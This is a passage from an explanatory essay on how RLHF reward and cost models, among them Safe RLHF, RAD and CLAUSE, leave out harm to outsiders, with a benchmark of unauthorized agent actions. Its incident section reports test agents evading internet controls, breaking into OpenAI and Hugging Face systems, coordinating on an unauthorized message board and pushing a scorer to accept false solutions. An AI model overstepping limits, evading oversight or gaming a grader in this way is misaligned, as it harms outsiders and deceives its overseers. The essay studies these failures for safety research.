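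Raters can also miss a loss completely. If a landlord asks for a firm letter to a tenant, a rater may prefer a letter that misstates the tenant's rights, because it is more persuasive and the rater doesn't know the law.

A task score can omit even more. Many language models now work as agents that run programs, browse the web and send messages. Suppose an agent gets 1 for solving an exercise and 0 for failing, whatever it does along the way. If breaking into a stranger's server makes success more likely, doing so raises the agent's expected score, and the stranger's loss is an omitted harm.

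### Labelling harm separately

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the constrained MDP, which has a separate reward and cost, to language models. They recruited 70 crowdworkers, who first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, theft, privacy violations and self-harm. The workers then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

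The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm labels and rankings trained a cost model. The cost C is positive for answers that the model classes as harmful and negative for those it classes as harmless. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

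Here a larger d makes the limit stricter, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces it.

Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds. The share of its answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The test prompts mostly concerned safety, so these percentages don't show how often either model would cause harm in ordinary use. The limit also wasn't the only cause of the improvement, because from the second round onwards the researchers added new prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

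Two comparisons from the first round give better evidence for the separate cost. When workers gave a single overall preference instead of two rankings, training improved harmlessness much less. Dai and colleagues also subtracted the cost from the reward at seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's ratings of the answers, none of the seven weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

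Unlike the costs in most robot benchmarks, this cost clearly covers harm to outsiders, because its categories include theft, terrorism and child abuse, which hurt people who never see the conversation. Other categories are different. Self-harm mainly concerns the user, and it is less clear who is harmed when an answer discusses controversial politics. But the workers judged only the text of single answers, so the cost includes harm to an outsider only if a reader could foresee it from that text. In the second and third rounds, the cost model agreed with the workers' safety labels on only about 85% of test answers.

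The learned cost comes from the same kind of formula as R, so the difference between two costs reflects how consistently people rank one answer as more harmful, not how much more damage it does. A difference of 3 corresponds to about 95% agreement. Raters might agree equally often that an insult is worse than a polite reply and that bomb-making instructions are worse than an insult. The two differences in cost could then be equal, although the second difference in harm is far larger.

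A limit on the average cost is also weaker when costs can be negative. If costs can't fall below zero, the limit at least caps how bad the tail can be. In Safe RLHF, harmless answers can have negative costs, which offset the costs of harmful ones. If 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and the other 5% have a cost of 19, the average is zero. If the harmless answers had a cost of −3, the harmful ones could have a cost of 57 and the average would still be zero.

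### Risk aversion about the learned reward

Chaudhary and colleagues object to Safe RLHF for this reason, and because it requires two learned models. They keep a single reward and maximize its CVaR. They start training on whole batches of answers, so that the model has enough good ones to learn from, then gradually drop the higher-scoring answers until only the worst fraction α of each batch remains.

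They tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one task, the model had to complete film reviews so that they sounded positive. In two others, it had to continue online text, some of it abusive, without being toxic. Existing classifiers supplied the rewards.

On the most negative film-review prompts, the average score was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with the risk-averse version. This gap is not much larger than the variation between training runs. The toxicity results were more consistent. Scores on the hardest prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 in one task and from 2.56 to 2.83 in the other. All these scores are averages over the hardest prompts, so they don't show how bad the model's worst answers were.

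The film-review score does not measure harm to anyone. The risk-averse model continued one damning review by praising the acting, which earned a higher score but would mislead anyone choosing a film. The toxicity score does measure some harm to outsiders, since abusive text hurts the people it attacks, but the classifier could still rate a polite lie about them as harmless.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model for many values of α, so users can choose how cautious it is each time they use it. This could be convenient for a user who bears the consequences of a bad answer. But if the answer could hurt someone else, that person has no say in the setting.

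### Limits on the tail of the learned cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) introduced HC-RLHF to improve the limit on cost. The method trains a model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests whether the finished model meets the real one with high confidence. This guards against a lucky sample, but the limit still applies to the average cost, so a developer could be almost certain that the average was acceptable even if one answer in ten thousand was disastrous.

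*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAD, which compares the whole distribution of the new model's costs with that of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Neither its average cost nor the CVaR of its cost at any level would then be higher.

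Dominance is hard to enforce directly, so RAD requires a minimum total improvement κ across quantiles:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q. This substitute counts improvements but not deteriorations, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't by itself guarantee dominance. Suppose the reference model's answers have a cost of 2 in 95% of cases and 10 in the rest. A new model whose answers have a cost of 0 in 95% of cases and 100 in the rest has a total improvement of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. It would pass with κ = 1.5, although the average cost has risen from 2.4 to 5 and the cost of the worst 5% of answers has risen from 10 to 100.

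A designer can reduce this problem by weighting the quantiles differently. With all the weight on the top 5%, the new model in this example would show no improvement and fail. In experiments, RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and stayed competitive in helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests outside its training data.

RAD changes how much weight the worst answers get, but its experiments use the same kind of harm labels as Safe RLHF, and those labels still determine whose losses count. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost to when the model writes its answer, leaving the underlying model unchanged, but the cost doesn't cover anyone new either.

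### The same mathematics without outsiders

A system can have budgets, prices and Lagrange multipliers without protecting anyone outside it. In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) train three cooperating agents to answer questions using a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. One agent edits a small working copy of the graph, another follows paths through it, and the third selects evidence for a language model to read. Each step earns the reward

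$$r' = r_{\text{acc}} - \lambda_{\text{edge}}c_{\text{edge}} - \lambda_{\text{lat}}c_{\text{lat}} - \lambda_{\text{tok}}c_{\text{tok}},$$

where r_acc rewards accuracy and the three costs count graph edits, steps taken and tokens selected. The operator can set a budget for each or fix its price, λ.

On one set of questions that require two linked facts, CLAUSE was 39.3 percentage points more accurate than the strongest comparable system and took 18.6% less time. Limiting the three costs saves the operator's computing resources and the user's time, but none of them would rise if CLAUSE gave a false answer that damaged a stranger's reputation.

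| Training method | What it measures | Whose loss this records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Preferences between answers | Mainly the user's, plus any harm to others that raters notice and care about |
| Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF and RAD | Cost learned from judgements of harm | Anyone whose harm the raters can foresee from the text |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning on film reviews | Positive tone | Nobody's |
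| Risk-averse fine-tuning on abusive text | Toxicity | People whom the text attacks, and its readers |
| CLAUSE | Accuracy, graph edits, steps and tokens | The operator's and the user's |

### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

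OpenAI let three outside investigators onto its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day intrusion that the agents coordinated among themselves. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used their unauthorized message board. These agents spent much of their effort trying to get the test's scorer to accept false solutions.

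Hugging Face had no part in the test but suffered the intrusion and had to investigate it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report thought the agent wasn't trying to break things and had behaved somewhat cautiously, but that caution, whatever its cause, didn't keep the agent out of another company's systems.

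The second incident took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Across 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet against real people or organizations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These runs weren't independent, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

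AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The most serious attempt failed because a person reviewing the agent's work refused to approve it. But outsiders had to spend time dealing with the agents, and AISI warns that several attempts nearly succeeded.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, so the counts aren't estimates of how often such things happen in ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. But agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

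The incidents show that agents pursuing a test objective can harm outsiders or try to, but they aren't evidence that risk aversion contributed. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence with a hard task, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of a specific instruction against it. AISI mentions neither risk-averse training nor a missing term in the reward.

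Training plausibly contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. The news site CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May and considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes reinforcement learning in its plans for improving alignment. According to The Decoder, METR called for investigations after the incident into whether specific training runs had reinforced such behaviour.

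Even if training was to blame, an omitted cost would be only one possible explanation. The agents might have learned to avoid harming outsiders in familiar situations but not in this one, or they might have mistaken their targets for part of the exercise. AISI couldn't be certain when its own agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

### A benchmark for unauthorized actions

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents overstep during ordinary office work, which incidents can't show. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and all the requests are harmless. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized. A program replays every change the agent made, checks whether the agent achieved the goal, and separately flags any change that isn't on the list.

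The tasks contain four kinds of trap. A request may be ambiguous, or the agent could mistake a similar-looking item for the right one. An authorized change may have knock-on effects, such as sending unwanted invitations to outside partners. Finally, the task may lead the agent to do something extra, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user asked only for a reply to a customer.

Eleven models each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 7.6% of runs at least one of these changes was visible outside the user's organization. Models that completed similar numbers of tasks could differ widely, as these five did.

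| Model | Goal achieved | Any unauthorized change | Unauthorized change visible outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 14.4% |

The models did worst on ambiguous requests. They had instructions to ask when a request was unclear, but in 38.8% of these runs they made a change without asking. The ambiguous tasks also inflate one of the headline results, that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts every attempt as successful. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

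SABENCH measures whether an agent's actions were authorized, not whether they caused harm. An extra comment on an internal ticket counts as a violation even if it helps everyone, while the purchasing agent that bought up the local supply of a medicine would pass because the firm had ordered the purchase. The benchmark's closest measure of effects on outsiders is the share of runs with unauthorized changes visible outside the organization, but it doesn't distinguish a stray calendar invitation from a leaked medical record.

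In another test on 115 tasks, instructions to confirm before acting reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models. They also reduced the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. A firm that measured only completed tasks would see the drop in goals achieved but not the drop in unauthorized changes, so it would have a reason to remove the instructions.
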